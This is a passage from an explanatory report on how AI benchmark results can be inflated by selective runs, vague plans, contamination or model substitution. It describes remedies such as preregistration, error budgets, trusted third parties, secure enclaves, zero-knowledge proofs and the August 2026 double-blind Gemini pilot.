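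The remedy is a registry that links each plan to a named person and eventually publishes all plans, including the failures. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* describes safeguards at two existing registries. AsPredicted flags and blocks nearly identical plans, and OSF makes every plan public after an embargo.

Detecting hidden runs requires a different register, which records each run when it starts and keeps the entry even if the run crashes or the evaluator abandons it. A developer working on its own computers can leave a run out, so the register is reliable only if every run needs something that an outsider controls, such as the test items, the answers or the computers. NIST's testing programme has this control because it holds the datasets and runs the tests. Arena has it too, since no variant can get a score without its voters, so it could publish a complete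 list of private tests. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tried and how they chose them, but acknowledge that declaring a number does not prove it is accurate.

### A fixed budget for errors

A register shows how many attempts a developer made, but readers still have to decide how much to discount the best one. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose deciding this in advance. Their Discovery Certification Protocol checks whether an AI research agent could have reached a result, such as a faster way to run database queries, without the experiments it ran.

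In the database audit, Ning and colleagues first used sealed data to check that the agent's solution beat a baseline. They then gave 96 fresh copies of the agent the same starting information but none of the experimental results. No copy came close enough to the original score to count as a success. If each copy had a 4.7% chance of succeeding, the chance of 96 failures in a row would be 0.953⁹⁶, or about 1%. Ning and colleagues therefore conclude with 99% confidence that the success rate is at most 4.7%, just under their preset limit of 5%. In another audit, on a packing problem, a fresh copy produced two solutions that were good enough, so the claim failed.

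Such an audit can reach a wrong conclusion by chance at several points, so the plan sets a total error budget of 5% and divides it among the checks. In the database audit, four checks received 0.5% each and three received 1% each. The probability that at least one check goes wrong cannot exceed the sum of these shares. Every audit that starts uses up its share of the budget, even if a researcher abandons it because it looks unpromising, and the records must include timeouts and crashes.

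The same idea could apply to the bookkeeping test. Suppose the developer wants to show that its model's true accuracy is above 80%, with at most a 5% chance of a false claim. With one attempt, it needs a score of about 82.9%. If it reserves five attempts and divides the 5% equally, allowing each a 1% chance of a false claim, it needs 84.2% on one of them. With 27 attempts, it needs 85.2%. If it abandons the first of five attempts, it still needs 84.2% on one of the remaining four.

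The evidence for the protocol is still limited. Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves and issued no formal certificate, because that would require an independent authority to hold the sealed test and the records. They audited agents' discoveries, and nobody has yet shown how well the method would work on a competitive leaderboard.

### Vague plans and undeclared changes

An evaluator can seal the plan "run GSM8K and report the accuracy" and follow it exactly, yet still choose how to extract the answers after seeing the replies. In Verma's experiment, that choice moved the score from 55% to 90%. The evaluator can prevent this by committing to the harness code and all its settings. The evaluator can also give the plan to an outsider before sealing it, to see whether they can run the test without asking questions. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* includes a template for studies that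 use language models, which researchers fill in by defining a valid answer, stating what they will do with an unreadable one, and setting the rate of invalid answers at which they will give up on a model.

Even a precise plan doesn't guarantee that the published report follows it. The hash check covers only the plan, so someone has to compare the report with the plan. Evaluators can make this easier by listing every change and giving the result under both the original rule and the new one. Ning and colleagues did this when they changed how one audit treated timeouts, and the verdict was the same under both rules.

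### Registration in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have registered their plans in advance for decades. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register that outcome in advance. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other outcome, which researchers could have presented as the main result if they hadn't registered one.

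The timing fits the idea that registration stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome afterwards, but other things changed too. Standard treatment for heart disease improved, for example, which left new drugs less room to show a benefit. All the later trials were registered, so there is no unregistered group from the same years to compare them with.

Some psychology journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone collects the data, and publish it as a registered report. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44% of 71 registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary articles from the same period. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but it overstates the effect of advance commitment alone, because journals publish registered reports whatever the result, while ordinary studies with negative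 results often go unpublished. More than half of the registered reports also repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose to repeat studies whose findings they doubt.

Registering a clinical trial does not prevent researchers from switching its main outcome. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials and found that 147 were adequately registered. In 46 of those 147 (31%), the published main outcome differed from the registered one. They could judge the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of these it favoured a statistically significant result. These counts do not show why each team made the change.

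Journals don't reliably correct misreported outcomes either. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the trials' plans. They found misreported outcomes in 58 trials and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters.

### Rerunning a study on the next model

In a medical trial, researchers can register their plan before any patient has received the treatment. But a language model is available from the day of its release, so a researcher can try 50 prompts and then register the best one. Researchers can rule this out by committing to a test on something that does not exist yet.

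Thomas, Gligorić and Shah tested this idea in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking*, for studies that use a language model to label data. In these studies, a researcher can adjust the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion, which is a form of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result). The paper's protocol requires the researcher to register the full procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

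They used two tasks with no true effect. In one, a model judged whether 100 peer reviews were written by AI, although all dated from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available. In the other, it compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day actually had fewer calories in about half the pairs, so a researcher could not honestly claim that people had cut down.

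Thomas, Gligorić and Shah ran both tasks on 20 models from four developers, using 11 configurations. Some configurations used leading instructions or worked examples, while others changed the randomness of the output or put ten items in one prompt. Fourteen of the models came out before the registration and six afterwards. Whenever a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it also produced one on the next model released that gave usable answers.

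| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Result that counted as a false effect | At least 3% labelled AI | Second day chosen in at least 53% of pairs |
| Model-configuration pairs with usable results | 197 | 184 |
| False effects | 23 | 44 |
| False effects that disappeared on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Disappeared in the preregistered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

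The preregistered test compared GPT 5.4, the last model before the registration, with Grok 4.20, the first one after it. Six of the seven false effects on GPT 5.4 disappeared on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was missing from the registered list of earlier models, but leaving it out would not have weakened the result, because all five false effects on GPT 5.3, the model before it, also disappeared on Grok 4.20.

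Much of this could be noise. With only 100 pairs of diaries, chance alone would produce a score of at least 53% about 31% of the time. A conventional significance test would require 59%, which only two of the 184 results reached. Because 24% of all the diary results crossed the 53% threshold, about 76% of the false effects would disappear on the next model even if a configuration's past success predicted nothing. The observed figure was 72.7%. For the peer reviews, the same calculation gives 88%, but only 73.9% disappeared, so some of those manipulations did carry over.

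The protocol still protects readers because it stops researchers from searching for a configuration that produces an effect. A researcher free to try all 11 configurations on a model could have found a false effect in the diaries with 15 of the 18 models that gave usable results. If the researcher had to register one successful configuration and then use it on the next model, the false effect would have reappeared in 12 of 44 cases (27%).

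The protection was weaker but still substantial when the researchers simulated a more cunning opponent. At least 60% of the false effects disappeared when the opponent registered the configuration that had worked best or most often so far. The figure was at least 50% when all the models came from one developer, though some of those samples were very small. When the researchers resampled the diaries to create a true effect, the next model detected it about as often as a rerun on the original model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

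These results do not show that advance commitment makes benchmark rankings more accurate. The experiment used models as measuring instruments, so a researcher could replace one with another, but a benchmark measures the model itself, so a developer cannot substitute another company's later release. The developer could instead commit to a plan and then run it on questions written afterwards. The experiment does not show how many flattering scores this would eliminate or how often it would change the ranking.

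### A poor test, run as planned

Committing to a test in advance cannot remove contamination or correct a wrong answer key. The remedy is to have people who did not write the items check them, and to correct or replace the bad ones.

Even when a test is sound and everyone runs it honestly, the top score tends to be too high. Each developer might enter only one model under a sealed plan, but readers then pick out the top score, and the top model has usually had some luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* for a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, which the researchers estimated was about 0.9 points too high. The record on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points.

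The error comes from having only 500 items, so keeping them secret does not help. Using more items would reduce the error, and so would scoring the winner again on new ones. Xu and colleagues also offer a statistical correction, which they checked by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

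## Who asks for advance commitment, and who practises it?

Since 2025, US and international bodies and several groups of researchers have recommended that evaluators fix their criteria before they see results. All the guidance is voluntary, and only one document makes a timestamped plan a separate step. Public records show few evaluators following the advice, but they can't show how many fix their criteria privately, because outside assessors mostly work for AI developers under confidential contracts.

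### NIST's drafts

CAISI, the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models with the companies that make them, published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI wants evaluators to begin by documenting what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. The draft also compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration, according to a Manifund fundraising page written by the developer of PRML, the format for hashed test plans.

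This comparison is weaker than an instruction to register. An evaluator could document every criterion in a private file, which would give outsiders no better evidence of the order of events than the bookkeeping developer's hand-dated plan does.

NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST called the practices preliminary and asked which were already established and which were still emerging. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, and any final version would still be voluntary.

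In August, NIST released a broader draft, AI 200-2, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of AI systems. The announcement, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), does not mention preregistration. On 24 November, NIST released a further draft on studies of how much AI improves people's performance at a task. NIST invites comments on this draft until 22 February in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

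### The international network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 guide for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The glossary calls preregistration best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving experiments, and even drafting the report of results, before starting to set up the model.

But the guide does not include this among its steps. The steps do include defining in advance the capability being measured, recording every setting tried and discarded, and labelling each run's log with its purpose. An evaluator who followed them would have a good private record of how the test developed, but a customer who wanted to know whether the pass threshold was set first would still have to trust the evaluator's dates.

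The guide also cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The guide does not list preregistration among the code's requirements.

### PREP-Eval and frontier auditing

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, give the most explicit instructions. At the end of the third of their protocol's six phases, the evaluator submits the plan to a timestamped repository before collecting any data. In the last phase, the evaluator explains every departure from the plan and submits the final report. Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six examples, including a customer service agent and a choice between two face recognition systems.

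PREP-Eval lets evaluators change the plan at two points after registering it. They may adjust the procedure after a pilot test, which is often necessary because pilots reveal broken software and unclear questions. They may also adjust the analysis after a first look at the full data, which is riskier. By then, the bookkeeping developer could already see that its model had failed 18 of the 20 ambiguous items. Explaining the change helps, but readers also need the result under the original analysis, and the protocol's summary does not require evaluators to report it.

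In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety claims. A contract would set the scope of each audit. The paper recommends preregistration as an additional safeguard, with the auditor specifying the questions, metrics and criteria for success before knowing the results. A hash can't stop a company from committing to a threshold that any model would pass, so the auditor, rather than the company, should choose the criteria.

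Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. This is compatible with preregistration if the auditor completes the registered test as planned and reports the extra work separately.

| Guidance | Position on advance commitment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Compares it to scientific preregistration | Voluntary draft; comments closed 31 March |
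| NIST AI 200-2 | Not mentioned in the announcement | Draft; comments closed 6 October |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science guide | Best practice in the glossary, but not one of the steps | Advisory; issued July 2026 |
| PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues | A step of its own, using a timestamped repository | Voluntary; manuscript under review |
| Frontier auditing, by Brundage and colleagues | Recommended in addition to a contract | Proposal; published January 2026 |

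PRML's developer describes the growing support for preregistration as "independent convergence". These documents are independent of the developer but less independent of one another. Reuel, Paskov and Hernández-Orallo worked on both PREP-Eval and the auditing proposal, and Reuel is also a lead author of *Evaluation Cards*. In a February statement, NIST (2026) said that the international network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including AI 800-2.

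### Two counts of public practice

The lowest estimate of how often evaluators preregister comes from the same Manifund fundraising page. PRML's developer reports that the preregistration field in *Evaluation Cards* was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks, which must mean none, since a single benchmark would round to 0.2%.

This figure describes what benchmark authors have made public. Reuel and colleagues fill in their benchmark records with software that extracts information from papers and online repositories, so the field would stay empty if an author registered a plan but didn't mention it there. They left commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, because such commitments seldom appear in published documents. The median benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation filled in, so empty fields are common. The count is good evidence that public records of preregistration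 are very rare, but it can't show how many evaluators had a private plan.

The second count comes from Singapore, where the Global AI Assurance Sandbox helps companies find specialists to test the AI applications they use. Each engagement lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, according to the OECD. PRML's developer read all 29 case studies from 2025 and 2026 and could work out the rule for passing or failing in only three. Only one stated a numerical threshold, although the sandbox asks participants in writing to publish theirs.

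The developer has a commercial interest in a low count. On the page that reports it, the developer also asks for up to $25,000 to develop PRML and mentions talks about paid pilots worth €3,000 to €7,500 each. The developer has published the findings for each case study, so others can check them. The count also measures whether companies disclosed a rule, not when they chose it. The other 26 companies may have agreed a threshold before testing and left it out of the case study, while the three with a recoverable rule could have chosen it afterwards.

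### Plans in research papers and public challenges

The clearest public examples of advance commitment come from research papers, some of which go well beyond a dated plan. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) studies damage caused by AI agents. The researchers developed their test on four models, then froze the tasks, harness and analysis before querying three others. A review of their first plan had found five choices still open, such as how many cases they needed to calculate a miss rate, and they settled these in a second version. They also named a replacement in case one of the three models proved unusable. They later ran the test on two Claude models, but labelled those results exploratory and kept them out of the main totals.

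*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) takes a different precaution, with a conclusion written in advance for each possible outcome, including failure. The first stage missed all three of its thresholds, and the paper reports the failures. Its weakness is its use of the MD5 hash function, which is no longer binding because cryptographers can produce collisions in seconds. Nothing suggests that anyone exploited this, but SHA-256 would have ruled it out with no extra effort.

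Some preregistered plans constrain researchers less than the label suggests. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logs 147 amendments to its plan, each with a record of how it was checked, and discloses those that bear on its hypotheses where they are relevant. That is unusually open, but a plan that can change so often leaves researchers considerable freedom. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, offers as evidence a registration timestamp that predates its preprint. Researchers normally have their results by the time they post a paper, so this doesn't show that the plan came before the results. The paper does list its departures from the plan.

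NIST publishes rules in advance for the tests it runs. NIST's *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* lists the metrics and defines success for each track of the competition. For another programme, ARIA, NIST (2024) published a test plan on 21 May 2024 and changed it 15 days later to require every application to go through all three levels of testing. The plan's revision history gives the date and content of the change. A competition organiser has a practical reason to publish rules in advance, because participants need to know them before they enter, but a developer testing its own model has no participants to inform.

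### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks set some criteria in advance but leave important choices open. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It defined four levels of risk in each of four areas, including persuasion, and allowed OpenAI to release only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. Anyone can check that this rule came before the models OpenAI later rated under it.

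However, the framework described the levels in words, so OpenAI still had to choose the tests and decide which results would place a model at each level. In the bookkeeping example, this would be like a customer's contract requiring a "competent" model but letting the developer decide after the test what counts as competent.

In August 2024 OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model as borderline medium on persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked its release. In April 2025 it removed persuasion, one of the four areas, from the risks that the framework tracks. It said the framework should focus on severe harms that meet certain criteria, such as being measurable and either immediate or irreversible. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and use, and by investigating misuse.

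After this change, later models no longer had to stay below the "high" threshold for persuasion. OpenAI had not publicly rated any model "high" in that category, so the change did not turn a known fail into a pass. Both versions of the framework are public and dated, so readers can see what changed and judge the explanation, which they can't do when a company sets and revises a threshold internally.

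### When a contract is enough

An assurance firm told PRML's developer that the firm's managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing starts. The developer calls this the best objection so far and accepts that the need for additional verification may be narrower than expected.

The firm is right when everyone who relies on the result also has the plan. Suppose the bookkeeping developer and its customer sign a test plan on 1 March, with a threshold of 85%, and each keeps a copy. The developer can't lower the threshold without the customer's consent, so a public hash would add very little. Unlike a hash, a contract can also require the developer to disclose every run, give the customer access to the logs and impose a penalty for breaking the rules. A regulator is in a similar position to the customer if it receives the plan before the test.

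A second customer, who reads only that the model "passed an independent assessment", is less well protected. This customer doesn't know the threshold or whether the developer and the assessor agreed to lower it halfway through. Both may have wanted a pass, particularly if the developer was paying and the assessor hoped for more work. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors generally work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that sometimes even their names are secret. Developers can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the public learns about it. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

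The amount of public proof needed also depends on the stakes. Singapore's sandbox does not grant regulatory approval, and the AI Verify Foundation, which helps run it, says that regulators receive the results only if a participant requests it and the regulator agrees. A missing threshold therefore matters less there than in a test that decides whether a company may sell a product. The stakes are higher in government tests of the most advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that in August the White House announced a finished framework without disclosing the document or its metrics. Even if officials fixed the criteria in advance, the public could not check later results against them.

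Companies could keep a contract confidential and still give outsiders some evidence. The two parties could timestamp a hash of the signed plan before testing and a hash of each amendment. They could then publish the threshold and the number of amendments with the result, and let a regulator or second auditor check the full text. This would fit Brundage and colleagues' distinction between an audit's scope, which may need to stay private, and basic information about who carried it out, when and how.

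It isn't yet clear whether customers want such proof enough to pay for it. PRML's developer has publicly committed to stop expanding the project unless, by 1 February 2027, an organisation requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, a paid project closes, or another testing tool includes PRML as an option. The developer has already changed these conditions once. The original deadline was 1 December 2026, and the only criterion was adoption by another testing tool. The developer disclosed the change on 29 August, when no customer had yet paid for a pilot, and explained that the new date reflected pending funding decisions.

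## How can outsiders check a test that stays secret?

Suppose the accountants who wrote the 500 bookkeeping questions keep them private, even from the developer, so that no model can train on them. The developer won't give the accountants its model because competitors could copy it. A customer who can see neither the questions nor the model has to decide whether to believe a published score of 80%.

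A published hash commits an evaluator to the text of the questions, but the evaluator could still run a different test, run the right test on a different model, or invent the score. The customer needs evidence that the reported score came from running the committed questions on the named model.

Evaluators usually reach a private model through its developer's online interface, so the developer receives every question. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that 42% of the research papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, about 4.7 million items in all. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check whether the developer complies. Alternatively, the developer could give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Double Blind Evals*,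 Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

### A third party that holds both

The simplest solution is for both sides to give their secrets to a third party they both trust, who runs the test and publishes the score. NIST's testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), works this way. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both the models and the data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

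AITE is still small. NIST launched it with three tests and results from a single model. The tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST planned to begin the evaluation period in August 2026. It eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but has set no dates for adding them because progress depends on its capacity and on who takes part.

This method needs no special hardware, and NIST has no model of its own to promote. But readers have to trust NIST completely, because they couldn't tell from the published score if it had run the wrong version of a model or an employee had leaked the data. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline.

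### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that keeps data encrypted while computing and can prove to outsiders which software it runs. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's signature. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt all of the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also produces an attestation, which is a signed list of hashes covering each layer of software as it loads.

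For the bookkeeping test, the accountants and the developer would each request an attestation before sending anything. Each request contains a fresh random number, so nobody can answer it with an old attestation. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. If both checks pass, the accountants send their questions and the developer sends its model to the enclave over encrypted connections. The software runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

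The hashes are useful only if both sides know what software they represent. Ideally, the software is open source and anyone who builds it from the same source gets an identical file, with the same hash. The chip's own firmware is closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that part. As Trask and colleagues point out, a signed hash also offers little protection if an administrator can log in afterwards and change the program, so the enclave's operating system must not allow remote logins.

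A developer may also want to hide some of the code that runs its model, but hidden code could copy the questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code while a program checks that those parts call only functions on an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data anywhere. Evaluators can hide parts of their scoring code in the same way.

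The protection fails if the chip's secrets leak, or if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. Running a model in an enclave adds little computing time. When Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B, a small open language model, an item took 0.0535 seconds in an enclave and 0.0530 seconds on the same machine without one, a difference of 1%. The largest slowdown among their four models was 18%. They timed only ten samples per model, so these figures are rough.

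Rajore and colleagues also tried secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides' computers exchange encrypted messages and neither side has to trust a chip manufacturer. With this method, Llama 2 7B took 12.3 seconds per item, about 230 times as long. For a test of 5,153 items, the computers would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data, compared with 26 gigabytes for an enclave. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture, and the most efficient systems assume that both follow the protocol.

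### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outside evaluators had tested a private Google model in an enclave without showing Google their questions. An earlier trial in 2024, involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material. It ran GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

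The 2026 pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, on two sets of private prompts. AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, ran one test with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. The pilot used a reserve set that no model had processed, with prompts designed to elicit harmful replies on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test, using its own prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

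The parties used PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, the evaluator prepares its prompts and scoring code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
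3. Each side requests the signed hash of the enclave's software and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real code and private data, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the results to whichever parties they chose beforehand.

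The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud. AVERI encrypted the AILuminate prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies in either test, and neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

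Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method shows only overall scores leaving the enclave, but AVERI needed the full replies to leave too because people were marking them. The enclave's evidence therefore covers how the model produced the replies but not how AVERI marked them.

The paper reports neither scores nor the number of prompts the evaluators used. It shows that two organisations can run a test under these conditions, but not how safe the model was or whether keeping the prompts secret changed the result. Its authors all work for the five organisations that took part.

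### How much the pilot depended on Google

Trask and colleagues disclose three weaknesses. First, Google's system for running Gemini includes private code that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or check it against an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement. Second, the source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't build an identical copy because each build requires private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

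These weaknesses matter more because Google owned both the model and the cloud, so in the pilot AVERI relied partly on Google for assurance that Google could not read AVERI's prompts. An enclave would protect the accountants well if the bookkeeping developer rented it from an unrelated company, because the developer would need that company's help to cheat.

The arrangement was still much safer than sending the prompts through Google's ordinary interface, where they could end up in training data because of one forgotten log file. Google would probably have had to subvert its own security system on purpose to read them in the pilot. The pilot therefore protects well against accidental leaks but less well against a developer determined to cheat.

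Using a different company's cloud, or an independent service to verify the attestation, would reduce this dependence. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that runs language models privately on Intel and Nvidia hardware and lets users verify the sources of trust separately. The system ran Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The largest models need many processors working together, a setup the Google pilot did not attempt. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

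### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A developer can use one to show that a particular model produced a set of answers, and readers don't have to trust the developer or a chip manufacturer.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents software that makes these proofs for many kinds of model. The developer first converts the model into a fixed list of arithmetic operations and generates two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. For each item *x*, the developer runs the model with its secret weights *W* and computes a proof that the answer is *y*. Anyone with the checking key can then confirm that a model whose weights have the hash H(*W*) gives *y* for *x*, without learning *W*. If H(*W*) is the same in every proof,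 the developer used the same model throughout.

The developer can publish all the proofs, which lets readers calculate any measure but also shows them the model's answers. It can instead combine the proofs into one proof of the overall accuracy. This keeps the answers private but can hide important differences. For example, a face recognition system could score well overall and still do badly on women or people with darker skin.

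In 2024, making one of these proofs for a language model with only 250,000 parameters took about 46 minutes and required a key of 219 gigabytes. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. Each token a language model writes needs a separate proof, so if the replies to the 500 bookkeeping questions averaged 100 tokens, proving them all would take about 4.4 years of computing, though many machines could share the work. Newer proof systems may be much faster, but the largest models, with a trillion parameters or more, are millions of times larger than this one.

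The developer still sees the questions in a zero-knowledge proof of this kind, because making the proof requires both the weights and the questions, and only the developer has the weights. The proof can stop a developer from inventing a score, but it can't stop the developer from training its next model on the test. South and colleagues suggest that a company could use the method to show progress on its own private benchmark, publishing only the benchmark's hash. They acknowledge that such a score would mean nothing without further evidence of what the benchmark contains.

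| Method | Who can see the items | What readers have to trust | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface | The author and the developer | The developer and the evaluator | None |
| Third party | The author and the third party | The third party | None |
| Secure enclave | The author | The agreed software, and that the chip manufacturer and cloud company don't collude | 1% to 18% more time in Rajore and colleagues' tests |
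| Multi-party computation | The author | The cryptography, and usually that both sides follow the protocol | About 230 to 1,460 times as long in the same tests |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer, and readers unless the proof hides the items | The cryptography | 46 minutes per token for a tiny model in 2024 |

### Showing the auditor one test and using another

A customer might want an independent auditor to check the bookkeeping questions. The auditor could read a random sample, as in the spot checks described earlier, and would probably find any widespread faults. But Rajore and colleagues point out that a dishonest author could show the auditor a good set of questions, then use a poor one in the test.

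They close this gap with a commitment. The author gives the same commitment to the auditor and the developer, and must prove during the test that the questions match it. Without an enclave, this requires a zero-knowledge proof. With an enclave, the author sends it the questions and their salts, and the software inside recomputes the hash. The software could start the test only if the hash matches the commitment, then print the hash beside the score. The customer would then compare it with the hash in the auditor's report.

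If the author won't show the auditor any questions, the auditor can run a checking program inside the enclave and receive only a pass or a fail. A program can easily find duplicate questions or missing answers, but it is less likely to detect that an answer uses last year's tax rate.

The Google pilot could have used such a commitment, but Trask and colleagues don't mention one. Without one, anyone who audited the prompts later would have to take the evaluators' word for which ones they had used.

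### PeerBench

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system in which many authors contribute small secret tests and check one another's work. A contributor first commits to a test's questions and scoring program by publishing a hash. A central server then gives the test to every registered model, and the contributor scores the answers.

The server randomly assigns at least three reviewers, who see a small random part of the test as images to make copying harder. They check that part against the hash, rerun the scoring and rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. When PeerBench permanently retires the test, it publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews so anyone can check them against the hash. In the full design, contributors and reviewers also pay a deposit, which they lose if they cheat.

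The reviews determine how much each test counts towards a model's overall score. If *q* is the average rating and *r* is the contributor's reputation, the weight is

max(0, 0.7*q* + 0.3 × min(2, *r*/100)).

A test rated 2 from a contributor with no reputation gets a weight of 1.4. A test rated 0 from a contributor with a reputation of 200 gets 0.6, so a contributor's good record can give weight to a mediocre test. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as open to change. Their rule for reviewers has a similar problem, because reviewers gain reputation when their ratings agree with the consensus. A reviewer who spots a mistake everyone else missed may therefore lose reputation.

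The larger weakness is that developers can see the questions. Wohnig and colleagues want models to take tests in a sealed environment, but their prototype sends the questions to the developers' own interfaces. A developer could record the questions and train its next model on them while the test is still in use. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a new model's first score as preliminary until the tests written before the model arrived have been retired.

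The paper also describes a fairer method, in which all the models take a new test at the same time and nobody uses it again. This would need a constant supply of good questions and make it hard to compare models from different rounds. The prototype instead prioritizes scoring new models immediately. The paper doesn't test whether deposits and reputations deter cheating.

### Whether customers get the model that took the test

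A customer who buys the bookkeeping model may get a different model from the one that was tested. Meta, for example, entered a special variant of Llama 4 Maverick on LM Arena. In the pilot, Google supplied the weights, and Trask and colleagues describe no check that these were the weights of the public Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

South and colleagues propose letting customers challenge an answer they have received by demanding a zero-knowledge proof that it came from a model with the same H(*W*) as the tested one. Because proofs are slow to generate, the developer gives the answer immediately and the proof later. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, 29 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. Someone has to pay for each proof, which covers only the challenged answer.

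Enclaves could make this check much easier. The software in the test enclave could hash the model's weights and report the hash with the score. If the developer also ran its public service in an enclave, customers could check that the hashes matched. *OpenPcc* shows that an enclave can serve a small language model on hardware already on sale, though a developer would still have to include the weights in the enclave's attestation.

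The hash should cover the model's settings, standing instructions and any tools or filters, as well as its weights. Verma's experiment with reply lengths showed that a model's score also depends on its settings. Every update would change the hash, so customers would know that the published score belonged to an earlier version.

### Whether the questions are any good

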